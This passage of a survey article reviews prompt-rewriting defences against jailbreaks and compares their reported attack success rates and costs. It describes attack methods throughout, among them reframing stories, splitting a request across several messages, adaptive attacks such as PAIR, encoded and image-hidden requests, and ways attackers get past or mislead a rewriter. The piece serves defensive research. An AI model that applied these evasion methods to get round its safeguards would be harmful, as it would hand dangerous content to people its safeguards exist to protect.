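
Rewriting is a much weaker defence when the harm lies in the meaning or when the attacker expects it. Against 100 public reframing attacks on newer open models, a vote over seven rewritten copies gave no measurable protection. Attackers who could revise their prompts against SemanticSmooth succeeded less often than they did without the defence. On Vicuna, they still succeeded on 23% to 86% of requests, depending on the study, the attack and the version of the defence.

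### Can a rewrite remove an attack made of meaning?

A reframing attack depends on a role, a story or a reason for asking, and a rewriter that preserves the prompt's meaning preserves those too. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of prompt, preserving meaning conflicts with disrupting the attack.

The objection is that if a rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning, a model that responds to meaning should respond in the same way, and if it changes the meaning, ordinary users will lose part of what they asked for.

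Rewriting can still change the outcome when the harm lies in the meaning, because models also respond to wording. A model can refuse a request in one tense or language and answer it in another, so a faithful paraphrase may turn an answer into a refusal, or the reverse. Pratap and colleagues suspect that some paraphrases in their tests happened to use wordings that refusal training had missed.

The second half doesn't account for rewrites that remove one part of a prompt and keep another. When a summary reduced the lighthouse keeper's prompt to a question about tying a bowline, it dropped the novel and the young sailor but kept the task. If a story prevents the target model from refusing a harmful request, removing the story may be enough to make it refuse, even though this slightly changes the prompt's meaning. Ji and colleagues say that their seven operations preserve meaning "to varying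 degrees", and the two that change a prompt most, summary and markdown formatting, worked best against PAIR.

The trained summariser in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* stopped nearly all persuasive prompts, but it also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10.

In some prompts, the frame can't be cleanly separated from the request. Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse on a children's ward. What is the highest safe dose of this medicine?" The first sentence could be true and relevant, or a pretext, and the text alone doesn't reveal which. A summariser that always keeps the sentence will pass any pretext on to the model, but always dropping it means real nurses get a worse answer.

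Other attacks split the harmful request into several questions that each look innocent. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 such conversations, each four messages long, with a program monitoring them for signs of harm, and 42.1% ended in a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 of their single-message attacks but gave a harmful answer in 75.7% of these conversations.

They did not try rewriting on the conversations, but there is little reason to expect it to help. SemanticSmooth rewrites only the current message, and if that message is an innocent question, its summary will be too. Summarising the whole conversation might reveal the user's purpose, but nobody seems to have tested that as a rewriting defence.

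### An audit of seven rewrites and a vote

The audit that Pratap and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most direct test of the objection. They ran six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation and sent each one 100 jailbreaks. Most came from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and the researchers wrote some themselves. The attacker did not know which defence was in place. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the answers as harmful or not, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

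Before inspecting the results, the researchers wrote down two predictions that followed from the objection. Attacks should succeed at least as often on the defended models as on the undefended ones. For each prompt, nearly all seven copies should draw refusals, or nearly all should draw harmful answers. They report that both predictions came true. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

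| Target model | No defence | Seven rewrites and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 16.00 |

The mean rose by 2.67 points, which might suggest that rewriting made the models less safe. The undefended figure is 80 successes in 600 conversations, and the defended figure is 192 in 1,200. Together that is 272 in 1,800, or 15.1%, and the standard test for two proportions gives:

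z = (0.160 − 0.133) ÷ √[0.151 × 0.849 × (1/600 + 1/1,200)] ≈ 1.49

If the defence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14). That is too often to conclude that rewriting did harm.

This test pools six very different models. Comparing each model only with itself is more sensitive and gives p ≈ 0.05, the usual threshold. Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent, but the defended models each had 200 conversations from only 100 prompts, which the paper doesn't explain. If each prompt ran twice and usually had the same outcome, the second run added little information, and counting each prompt once raises the within-model p-value to about 0.09. The audit therefore doesn't establish harm, though harm is possible.

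The lack of protection is clearer. On Phi-4 and Granite together, the success rate rose from 40% to 47%, with a margin of error of 8 to 10 points on the change, so the data are consistent with a reduction of two or three points at most. In the SemanticSmooth tests, by comparison, uniform sampling cut the success of hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna by 40% or more.

However, we can judge protection only from those two models. The other four refused every attack even without a defence, so rewriting could not have improved their results.

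### How far does the audit reach?

The audit may not have tested the strongest form of SemanticSmooth. Pratap and colleagues mention the trained policy when they introduce the defence, but they do not describe training one or report results with it. The configuration they report uses seven meaning-preserving copies, presumably one for each of SemanticSmooth's seven operations. If so, summary and markdown formatting would supply only two of the seven votes, and the other five copies could outvote them every time.

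The near-unanimous votes count against that explanation. If almost every copy of a successful jailbreak drew a harmful answer, any summaries among them must have failed too. Success rates for each operation would settle this, but the paper reports only totals and omits the distribution of votes.

The prompts may also have been unusually hard to summarise. The one that Pratap and colleagues print in full sets up a role-play and ends by asking only for a short acknowledgement, leaving the real request for a later message, so a summary of the prompt can't reveal it. If many of the 100 prompts were like this one, the audit was a poor test of whether summaries can separate a request from its framing.

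The researchers also did not measure whether the rewrites, which failed to protect the models, worsened answers to harmless prompts.

Self-denoised smoothing, a related defence in the same audit, had more varied effects. It hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. It cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, a fall far too large to be chance. On Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). Pratap and colleagues argue that filling the gaps in a role-play most naturally restores the role-play. That explanation fits Phi-4 better than Granite, where losing some of the content evidently helped.

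In a much smaller test, the benefit again depended on the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* had each target model paraphrase 20 attack prompts, half of them role-plays and half encoded or garbled, then answer the paraphrases. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B.

The rise is only two prompts, so it means little. The fall is harder to dismiss, but the judge in this test searched for refusal phrases and missed any that contained a curly apostrophe. In the study's larger set of undefended attacks, this error accounted for 49 of the 102 "successes" against Llama-3.1. Some of the apparent protection could therefore come from the judge's error rather than from rewriting.

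### When the attacker can practise on the defended model

In the audit, the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Ji and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, PAIR and the random-search method PromptRS, which could revise their prompts after each answer from the defended model. The table gives success rates in per cent for 150 requests.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Uniform sampling | Policy sampling | Summary only |
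|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR | 74.7 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 41.3 |
| Vicuna | PromptRS | 94.0 | 51.3 | 22.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 19.3 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 | PromptRS | 32.7 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 57.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | PromptRS | 85.3 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The policy at least halved the attack success rate in every row. Summarising every prompt came within six percentage points of the policy each time, a difference of at most nine requests, so most of the protection against an attacker who adapts doesn't require a trained network. However, the policy does much less damage to ordinary prompts than summarising them all.

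PAIR succeeded more often on two of the three models when it refined its prompts against the defence. With policy sampling on Vicuna, it kept 48% of its undefended success rate, compared with 23% in the transfer test. On GPT-3.5 it kept 38%, compared with 9%.

Llama-2 shows the opposite pattern. PAIR succeeded on 2.7% of requests when it could adapt to the policy and on 27.3% when it could not. Without a defence, it succeeded on 19.3% in the adaptive experiment and 83.3% in the transfer experiment, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how long the attack could run. Ji and colleagues do not explain the gap. A real attacker can reuse old prompts as well as write new ones, so 27.3% is the better guide to the risk.

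### Other teams' results

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, using a smaller version of Vicuna and adding Qwen2.5. The table gives PAIR's success rates in per cent against their version of SemanticSmooth.

| Defence | Test | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Transfer | 98 | 12 | 32 | 56 |
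| Uniform sampling | Transfer | 42 | 6 | 26 | 28 |
| Uniform sampling | Adaptive | 48 | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Policy sampling | Transfer | 22 | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| Policy sampling | Adaptive | 28 | 4 | 16 | 22 |

Adapting the attack made almost no difference here. Every rate for PAIR is an even percentage, which suggests that it was tested on 50 requests. If so, the largest gap between a transfer and an adaptive result is three requests.

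In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, SemanticSmooth lowered PAIR's adaptive success rate on Vicuna only from 92% to 86% when PAIR could revise each request up to 20 times. The studies differ in model size and probably in defence version, but the attacker's effort probably explains much of the difference in their results, so an adaptive success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

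A stronger attack can succeed more often than one adapted to the defence. Lin and colleagues also tried AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer program that combines jailbreak strategies in fluent prose, though only as a transfer attack. Against SemanticSmooth with policy sampling, it succeeded on 46% of requests to Qwen2.5, compared with 16% for the adapted version of PAIR. On GPT-3.5 the figures were 38% and 22%. SemanticSmooth's policy was trained on PAIR attacks in the original study, and if Lin and colleagues kept that training data, the defence they tested was already trained to handle PAIR.

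Their own system first damages random characters and words in each copy, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's operations. With a trained policy, it lowered adaptive PAIR's success rate to 22% on Vicuna, 2% on Llama-2, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 16% on GPT-3.5. Each result is an improvement of one to three requests out of 50.

The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a bound on the vote. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε using N copies, it is enough that each copy draws a refusal with probability α, where:

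α ≥ 1/2 + √[ln(1/ε) ÷ (2N)]

For ten copies and ε = 5%, α has to be at least 89%. The bound therefore covers attacks that already fail on nearly nine copies in ten. It doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower α, which is what an adaptive attack tries to do. Lin and colleagues connect the bound to their method by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to how much of the prompt they disrupt. That assumption is reasonable for a fragile suffix, but it may be false for a story that still makes sense with some of its words changed.

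Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that attackers who planned for existing defences also reliably got past them in systems that fetch documents to answer a question. The attacks were hidden in the fetched documents.

### Suffixes that nobody has adapted

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues adapted GCG, the search that produces nonsense suffixes, because it cannot calculate gradients through a rewriter.

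This is an obstacle for one algorithm, and it doesn't prove that suffixes can't survive a rewriter. PromptRS finds its changes by trial and error, and Ji and colleagues adapted it easily. A suffix search could work the same way, but it would need many more attempts. Attackers might also look for a suffix that the rewriter copies out unchanged. Jain and colleagues got Llama-2 to copy a chosen string this way, but did not go on to use the result to jailbreak a target model.

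Random variation in the rewrites would slow such a search by an unknown amount, because a suffix that worked once might fail on the next attempt. Rewriting worked best against suffix attacks, which succeeded at most 4% of the time under policy sampling in both studies, but these results have not been tested against adaptive attacks.

### Attackers with several attacks to choose from

An attacker who knows about a defence may be able to get past it by trying several existing attacks, without revising any of them, and keeping whichever one works. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 requests. Their average success rate is 20%, but if they succeed on different requests, an attacker who tries all three gets 60 harmful answers.

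Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured this kind of combined rate on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts pictures as well as text:

combined success rate = (requests for which at least one attack succeeds) ÷ (requests tried)

Researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five were text encodings, such as formal logic, a cipher and computer code, and six put the request in an image. Without a defence, at least one disguise worked for 89% of the requests. With a version of SemanticSmooth that only summarised, the figure was 81%. When the researchers doubled one of its settings, probably the number of copies, the average success rate of the eleven disguises fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of requests for which at least one disguise worked rose to 83%.

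The two-point rise is only two requests and could be chance. More importantly, most papers would report about 22%, while an attacker with a full set of disguises could achieve more than 80%.

The comparison puts SemanticSmooth at a disadvantage, because six of the attacks hide the request in a picture, which a summary of the text presumably leaves unchanged. Encoded text is also a different problem from a story. Its harmful meaning is intact, but a rewriter has to decode it before the target model can recognise that meaning, and an instruction to summarise doesn't include decoding.

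Another experiment in the study shows that rewording can hide harm. The safety classifier WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks when it read a model's exact transcription of the attack images, but only 42% when the model had reworded the text without decoding it. Asking the model to state the underlying request plainly raised the rate to 69%. The reworded versions kept 25% of the original request's content words, while the transcriptions kept about 80%. Rewording also lowered the block rates of four other classifiers by 42 to 47 percentage points. A chat model's refusals may depend less on particular words than these classifiers' decisions do, but the results are still a reason to tell a rewriter to make the request explicit, since asking for different wording may produce something vaguer.

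### Can the text mislead the rewriter?

The rewriter receives the attacker's text first, and it is usually a language model with its own weaknesses. It may follow an instruction in the prompt instead of rewriting it, or copy a passage that it should have changed. SemanticSmooth uses the target model as the rewriter, so an attack that works on the model in one role may also work in the other.

The best evidence comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which the user is honest but somebody has hidden instructions in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that having a second model clean the text first stopped nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but that an attacker who revised the text with the cleaner in mind could get past it.

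Other designs may be harder to mislead. The system in *PISanitizer* (2025) tells a model to follow any instructions in a document and finds hidden ones by checking which parts of the text receive the model's attention. To succeed, an attacker needs text that this first model ignores but the model that answers obeys. *PISanitizer* reports that the defence still worked against attacks that repeated the hidden instruction, told the first model to stay inactive, or used text optimised against the system.

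A jailbreak is harder to remove than an instruction hidden in a document. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' system, the cleaner is given the user's request and can remove anything in the document that doesn't belong to that task. When the user is the attacker, there is no trusted task to compare with, and the harmful request is the part of the prompt that a rewriter would normally keep.

An operator can make the rewriter harder to attack by using a different model from the one that answers and having it put its rewrite in a labelled field, so that a program can discard output in the wrong form. A program that only corrects spelling from a fixed vocabulary can't follow an attacker's instructions, but it also can't remove a story that disguises a harmful request.

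### No tests on current frontier models

No published study seems to have tested a prompt rewriter in front of a current frontier model, against either fixed or adaptive attacks. The adaptive results above come from Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5, which are all far less capable than the models people use now. The audit's models are newer but small enough to run on one workstation.

The closest test is in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), which covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It found that stripping certain characters from the data an agent reads made attacks less successful but greatly reduced utility. Removing characters from data is much cruder than rewriting a user's prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about paraphrase or summary.

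Results from older models could understate or overstate how well rewriting works with frontier models. A frontier model is probably better at refusing a plain harmful request, so recovering that request from a story is more useful. It should also be better at rewriting, and less likely to drop a user's conditions or answer the prompt by mistake. But a model that refuses well may already recognize the harmful request in simpler stories, as four of the six models in the audit did. The remaining attacks would then be subtler, with a believable reason for asking or a purpose spread over several messages, and a summary can remove the least from those.

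## Should the model answer the rewritten prompt, or only use it to judge the original?

SemanticSmooth and the single-paraphrase defence return the target model's answer to a rewritten prompt, so any condition the rewriter drops never reaches the target model. A system can avoid this by using the rewrite only to decide whether to refuse, then answering the original prompt. Backtranslation, the best-tested defence of this kind, stopped more attacks than paraphrasing in 11 of 13 comparisons, and most users with harmless prompts still got the original answer. Other systems tell the rewriter to remove the harmful aim, which can prevent harmful answers but may give users an answer to a question they didn't ask.

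### Drift and missed attacks in each design

| Design | What the user receives | If the rewriter damages a harmless request | If the defence misses an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the rewrite | An answer to the rewritten prompt | The answer gets worse | The attack still has to work in its rewritten form |
| Judge with the rewrite | A refusal, or an answer to the original prompt | Nothing changes unless the damage causes a refusal | The original attack gets its full answer |
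| Remove the harmful aim | An answer to a deliberately altered prompt | The answer gets worse, or addresses a different question | The target model reads the harmful request |

Using the rewrite only to judge the original prompt can let more attacks through. Suppose a rewriter alters 100 working jailbreaks, and the target model refuses 70 of the rewrites, answers 20 vaguely or off the point, and gives harmful answers to 10. If the system returns these answers, 10 attacks succeed. If it instead answers the original prompt whenever the model doesn't refuse the rewrite, 30 succeed, because the model also receives the 20 garbled attacks in their original, working form.

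Harmless prompts show the opposite pattern. If rewriting 100 of them causes 2 refusals and 15 poor answers, 17 users are refused or answered poorly when the model answers the rewrites, but only 2 are when the rewrites are used just to check for refusals. Judging with the rewrite is therefore better when rewriting makes the target model refuse attacks, but worse when it only makes attacks unintelligible. No published study seems to have compared the two designs using the same rewriter.

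### Backtranslation step by step

The word "backtranslation" usually means round-trip translation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use it for working back from an answer to the request behind it. With the request for a four-line autumn poem ending in "rain", their defence works like this:

1. The target model writes the poem. If it had refused, the user would have received a fixed refusal message and the process would have ended.
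2. Another language model reads the poem, without the prompt, and guesses what the user asked for. Its instruction tells it to choose the most harmful request if several would fit. Here it might guess "Write a short poem about autumn."
3. The system checks whether the guess fits the poem. If it doesn't, the user receives the poem.
4. The target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user receives the fixed refusal. Otherwise, the user receives the poem from step 1.

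The guess omits the length and the last word, but this does no harm because the system discards both the guess and the answer to it. For the same reason, users with harmless requests still get the original answer. Such changes matter only if they turn a harmless request into one that the target model refuses.

The check in step 3 reduces such mistakes. It measures how well the guess predicts the original answer:

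fit = (1 ÷ N) × sum over the first N tokens of log(probability of the token, given the guess and the earlier tokens)

Wang, Bai and colleagues set N to 150 and ignored any guess with a fit below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. On Vicuna, this raised the quality score for harmless prompts from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10 and left PAIR's success rate at 6%. A stricter limit of −1 raised quality only to 6.40 and let 10% of the attacks succeed. The check needs token probabilities, so the researchers left it out for GPT-3.5.

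An attacker can influence a request guessed from the target model's answer only through that answer. In one example, a paraphrase of a PAIR prompt kept the criminal role and the demand that the answer begin by agreeing, and GPT-3.5 complied. The request guessed from GPT-3.5's original answer was a single plain sentence, and GPT-3.5 refused it.

### How well backtranslation works

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench, so each request accounts for two percentage points of a result. They compared backtranslation with one GPT-3.5 paraphrase and with SmoothLLM using three copies of each prompt. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

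| Target model | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Nonsense suffix, transfer | 92 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN, transfer | 96 | 76 | 70 | 4 |
| Vicuna | PAIR, transfer | 92 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Vicuna | PAIR, adaptive | 92 | 98 | 96 | 44 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR, transfer | 36 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR, adaptive | 36 | 18 | 46 | 6 |
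| GPT-3.5 | PAIR, transfer | 64 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR, adaptive | 64 | 72 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Persuasive prompts | 92 | 80 | 62 | 30 |

Backtranslation's advantage is largest against fluent attacks, which a paraphrase tends to preserve. An adaptive attacker still beat backtranslation on 44% of requests to Vicuna, though paraphrasing gave no protection in that test. The judge counted only answers it rated 10 out of 10 as harmful (the persuasive prompts had a stricter judge), so some partly harmful answers may count as successes for the defence.

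Some of the protection may come from the word list the system uses to detect refusals. The system searches the target model's answers, including the first, for phrases such as "I cannot" and for the single words "illegal" and "unethical". A harmful answer that warns that the activity is illegal would therefore trigger the fixed refusal before any backtranslation took place. The undefended model and the paraphrase defence had no such filter. Running the word search alone would show how much it contributed.

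The same list can keep harmless users from getting answers. If someone asks whether they may collect rainwater and the model replies that this is not illegal, the system treats the reply as a refusal and withholds it.

The next table compares quality and speed. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the times are averages for harmless prompts to Vicuna on one GPU.

| Defence | MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 | MT-Bench, Llama-2 | MT-Bench, Vicuna | Seconds per prompt |
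|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 7.36 | 6.80 | 41.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.35 | 5.81 | 5.89 | 128.1 |
| Paraphrase | 8.43 | 7.23 | 6.69 | 45.4 |
| Backtranslation | 8.60 | 7.26 | 6.34 | 86.9 |

Backtranslation preserved quality slightly better than paraphrasing on two models but did worse on Vicuna. It returns the original answer unless it refuses, so Vicuna's loss of 0.46 points should come almost entirely from mistaken refusals. If each refusal scores 1 instead of the average 6.80, about 8% of the answers must have been refusals (0.46 ÷ 5.80). That is a high rate for ordinary questions, though variation in the judge's ratings could explain part of the loss.

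The defence roughly doubles the time per prompt, because the target model writes two answers. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the time to 49.9 seconds and raised the success rate of suffix attacks only from 2% to 4%. The user still has to wait for the check to finish, so a chatbot could not display the answer as the model writes it.

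Putting one example of a refused request before the prompt takes less compute than backtranslation and sometimes worked better. It let through 2% of PAIR's transfer attacks on GPT-3.5 and 10% of the persuasive prompts, compared with 12% and 30% for backtranslation. It was much weaker on Vicuna, where it let through 88% of adaptive PAIR attacks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that backtranslation depends on a target model that refuses plain harmful requests, and that it can fail if the answer itself is disguised, for example in a cipher that the guessing model can't read. Working from the answer might help against attacks that spread a request over several innocent-looking messages, since the final answer may reveal the hidden request, but they did not test such conversations.

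### SRD-GUARD scores several rewrites

Backtranslation checks for harm after the target model has answered, whereas *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, September 2026) checks the prompt first. It rewrites the prompt to make the user's purpose explicit and compares how risky the different versions look.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes five versions of the prompt. Its instruction is to state the user's objective directly, without adding new aims or softening harmful ones. Four small language models then score the original and each rewrite from 0 to 10 for risk, and the system averages the four scores for each text. It follows these rules:

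- If any of the six texts scores 6 or more, it blocks the prompt.
- If all six score below 3, it passes the original to the target model unchanged.
- In all other cases, it calculates Δ = average score of the rewrites − score of the original. If Δ is above zero, the target model receives the riskiest rewrite with a safety warning. Otherwise, it receives the original with a warning.

For example, if a prompt scores 3.5 and its rewrites score 4, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5, then Δ is 1.0 and the target model receives a rewrite that scored 5. Wang, Wan and Wang choose the riskiest version because the target model is more likely to recognise and refuse that version if it is harmful.

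SRD-GUARD mostly uses the rewrites to judge the original prompt but sometimes answers one of them. This can give a worse answer to a harmless user whose prompt falls in the middle range. If someone asks which houseplants are safe for a cat and the riskiest rewrite asks which ones poison cats, the answer may list the plants to avoid without naming a safe one.

The evaluation used 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, each disguised by three attacks, including a cipher and nested fiction. To measure false alarms, it used 300 harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard that sound harmful. The target models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version of Llama 3 with its safety training largely undone. The table gives average attack success across the three attacks and the share of harmless prompts refused, both in per cent. Intention Analysis, an earlier defence, has a model work out the purpose of a prompt before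 answering it.

| Defence | Attack success, Llama | False refusals, Llama | Attack success, DeepSeek | False refusals, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD-GUARD | 8.6 | 8.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Without rewrites | 49.3 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| With one scorer | 9.7 | 37.0 | 3.7 | 50.0 |
| Without the decision rules | 20.7 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 32.5 |
| Intention Analysis | 15.4 | 45.7 | 1.3 | 38.3 |

Rewriting reduced attack success the most, which is good evidence that a plainer version of a prompt helps other models detect harm. False refusals were only about two percentage points higher than in the undefended models. On Llama, most of the protection must come from blocking, since Llama rarely refuses anything itself.

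Some of the results for other settings are hard to explain. In tests with the cipher on Llama, using five rewrites instead of one cut false refusals from 24% to 8%. But the system blocks a prompt if any rewrite scores 6 or more, so extra rewrites should cause more false refusals. Adding a fifth scorer raised attack success from 15% to 34% and false refusals from 8% to 32%. Wang, Wan and Wang suggest that the fifth scorer's scores fitted poorly with the others. They do not mention choosing the settings on separate prompts, so the published figures may be better than an operator would get with other models or traffic.

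Each prompt requires five rewrites and 24 risk scores (six texts, each rated by four scorers). The paper warns that this takes much more hardware than a single classifier but gives no running times. It also reports no tests against adaptive attacks and no measure of answer quality on ordinary prompts.

### Removing only the suspicious parts

A prompt may contain both a legitimate request and something harmful. Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, presented at the AAAI conference, try to separate the two. Their system, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, works as follows:

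1. An encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses these lists into 128 numbers, which should divide into a harmful group and a harmless group.
3. A program draws a graph in which the tokens or phrases are points, and similar ones have stronger links. It measures how easily the graph would split in two.
4. A small classifier uses both analyses to decide whether the prompt is an attack.
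5. If it is, the system removes or rephrases the suspicious parts and passes the rest to the target model.

In step 2, training aims to make the two groups statistically independent by reducing their mutual information, the quantity behind IBProtector:

I(harmful; harmless) = H(harmful) + H(harmless) − H(harmful, harmless)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The graph measure in step 3 is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records the links, and it is small when only weak links connect two parts of the graph. In a graph of two words joined by a link of strength w, it equals 2w, so a link of 0.9 gives 1.8 and a link of 0.1 gives 0.2.

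These ideas suit a nonsense suffix, which has little to do with the request before it, better than a reframing attack, in which the attacker writes a closely related story around the request. Independence also doesn't show which group is harmful, and the paper doesn't explain how the system gets from a group of numbers back to the words it should remove.

Fang and Fang used three collections totalling 21,000 prompts, about half of them attacks or toxic text, and kept 15% of each collection for testing. The system detected 92.3% of attacks, wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and reduced harmful outputs by 87.4%. It took 12.3 milliseconds per prompt. It also detected 89.7% of 1,000 attacks of kinds absent from training. Detection on the main test sets fell to 82.7% without the autoencoder and to 85.3% without the graph.

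The paper does not name the target model that produced the harmful outputs, which makes the 87.4% hard to interpret. It also reports no test of the model's answers to prompts after the system had removed something from them. This matters because most of those prompts could be harmless. If 10 prompts in 10,000 were attacks, the system would catch about 9 of them and wrongly alter about 370 ordinary requests.

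### Removing the harmful aim

A rewriter can also be told directly to make a prompt safe. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, trace one such method, Dynamic Prompt Rewriting, to *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024). The rewriter is told to prevent misuse, protect sensitive information, clarify the task, and keep the prompt consistent with earlier messages. Halloran and Bhatt themselves rewrote poisoned training data, which cut the average success rate of hidden-trigger attacks from 74.6% to 30.7%.

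Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested Dynamic Prompt Rewriting on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker added to the user's prompt an instruction to use a malicious tool. Averaged over 13 models, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time without a defence, 56.9% with paraphrasing and 44.5% with Dynamic Prompt Rewriting. The benefit varied widely between models, and on GPT-4o the attack's success rate rose from 55.5% to 60.2%.

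Without an attack, the average share of tasks completed fell from 29.5% to 26.4%. Some models had larger drops, such as GPT-4o-mini, which fell from 50.0% to 29.7%. The average drop was smaller because several models could hardly do the tasks to begin with.

When a rewriter removes an attacker's added instruction, the user's honest task remains. Removing the harmful part of a plain harmful request leaves nothing useful, so the rewriter has to invent a substitute. *First Token Matters* (2026), which studies the internals of models and doesn't propose a defence, asks a model to make harmful prompts safe while changing as few words as possible. In one case, a request about teaching children to use firearms becomes one about teaching them to use tools.

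A target model that received the second version would give sensible advice about hammers and screwdrivers. An attacker would get nothing harmful, so the attack success rate would fall, but an instructor who wanted to teach firearm safety to teenagers could get the same advice. Unlike a refusal, this answer may look like a misunderstanding, and in less obvious cases the user may not notice the change.

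Ordinary utility tests would probably miss this problem, just as they can miss mistaken refusals. A better test would check whether the answers to XSTest's safe prompts address the original questions.

Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, had suitable prompts but did not report such a test. Their rewriter removes "unsafe or ambiguous intent while preserving the original objective", which is impossible if the objective is harmful. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model discards any answer it classifies as unsafe. Attack success fell to zero on both models tested, one of which had little safety training. Discarding every answer would also reduce attack success to zero, and the study does not report how many harmless users received a useful answer. It therefore can't show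 how much the rewriting contributed.

### Image generators that rewrite prompts

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published in October 2023, describes "prompt transformations", in which ChatGPT rewrote the user's text before the image generator received it. OpenAI did this partly to get better pictures and partly to make prompts comply with its rules, for instance by removing the names of public figures. It also used lists of blocked terms, and classifiers to refuse prompts that broke the rules.

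Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same practice for DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service, where it applies to every request by default. The rewriting adds descriptive detail and follows safety guidance on public figures, trademarked characters, violence and other subjects.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* printed more detailed instructions. Under these, ChatGPT had to replace a named person with a general description, such as "politician" for a president, even if the user asked it not to change the prompt. The rule also applied to misspelled names, but a name could stay if it would appear only as text in the picture. In another article, *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, The Decoder called the practice a stealth moderation system.

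Removing a name from an image prompt is easier than removing the aim from a harmful question. A user who asks for a picture of a famous politician feeding ducks can still get a picture of a politician feeding ducks, and will see at once that the face is wrong. When a model answers a rewritten text question, the rewrite may have changed the whole point of the question, and the user may be unable to tell. The developers' pages describe rewriting image prompts but don't report how often it stopped forbidden images or spoiled permitted ones, and no developer seems to have documented the same practice for ordinary text chat.
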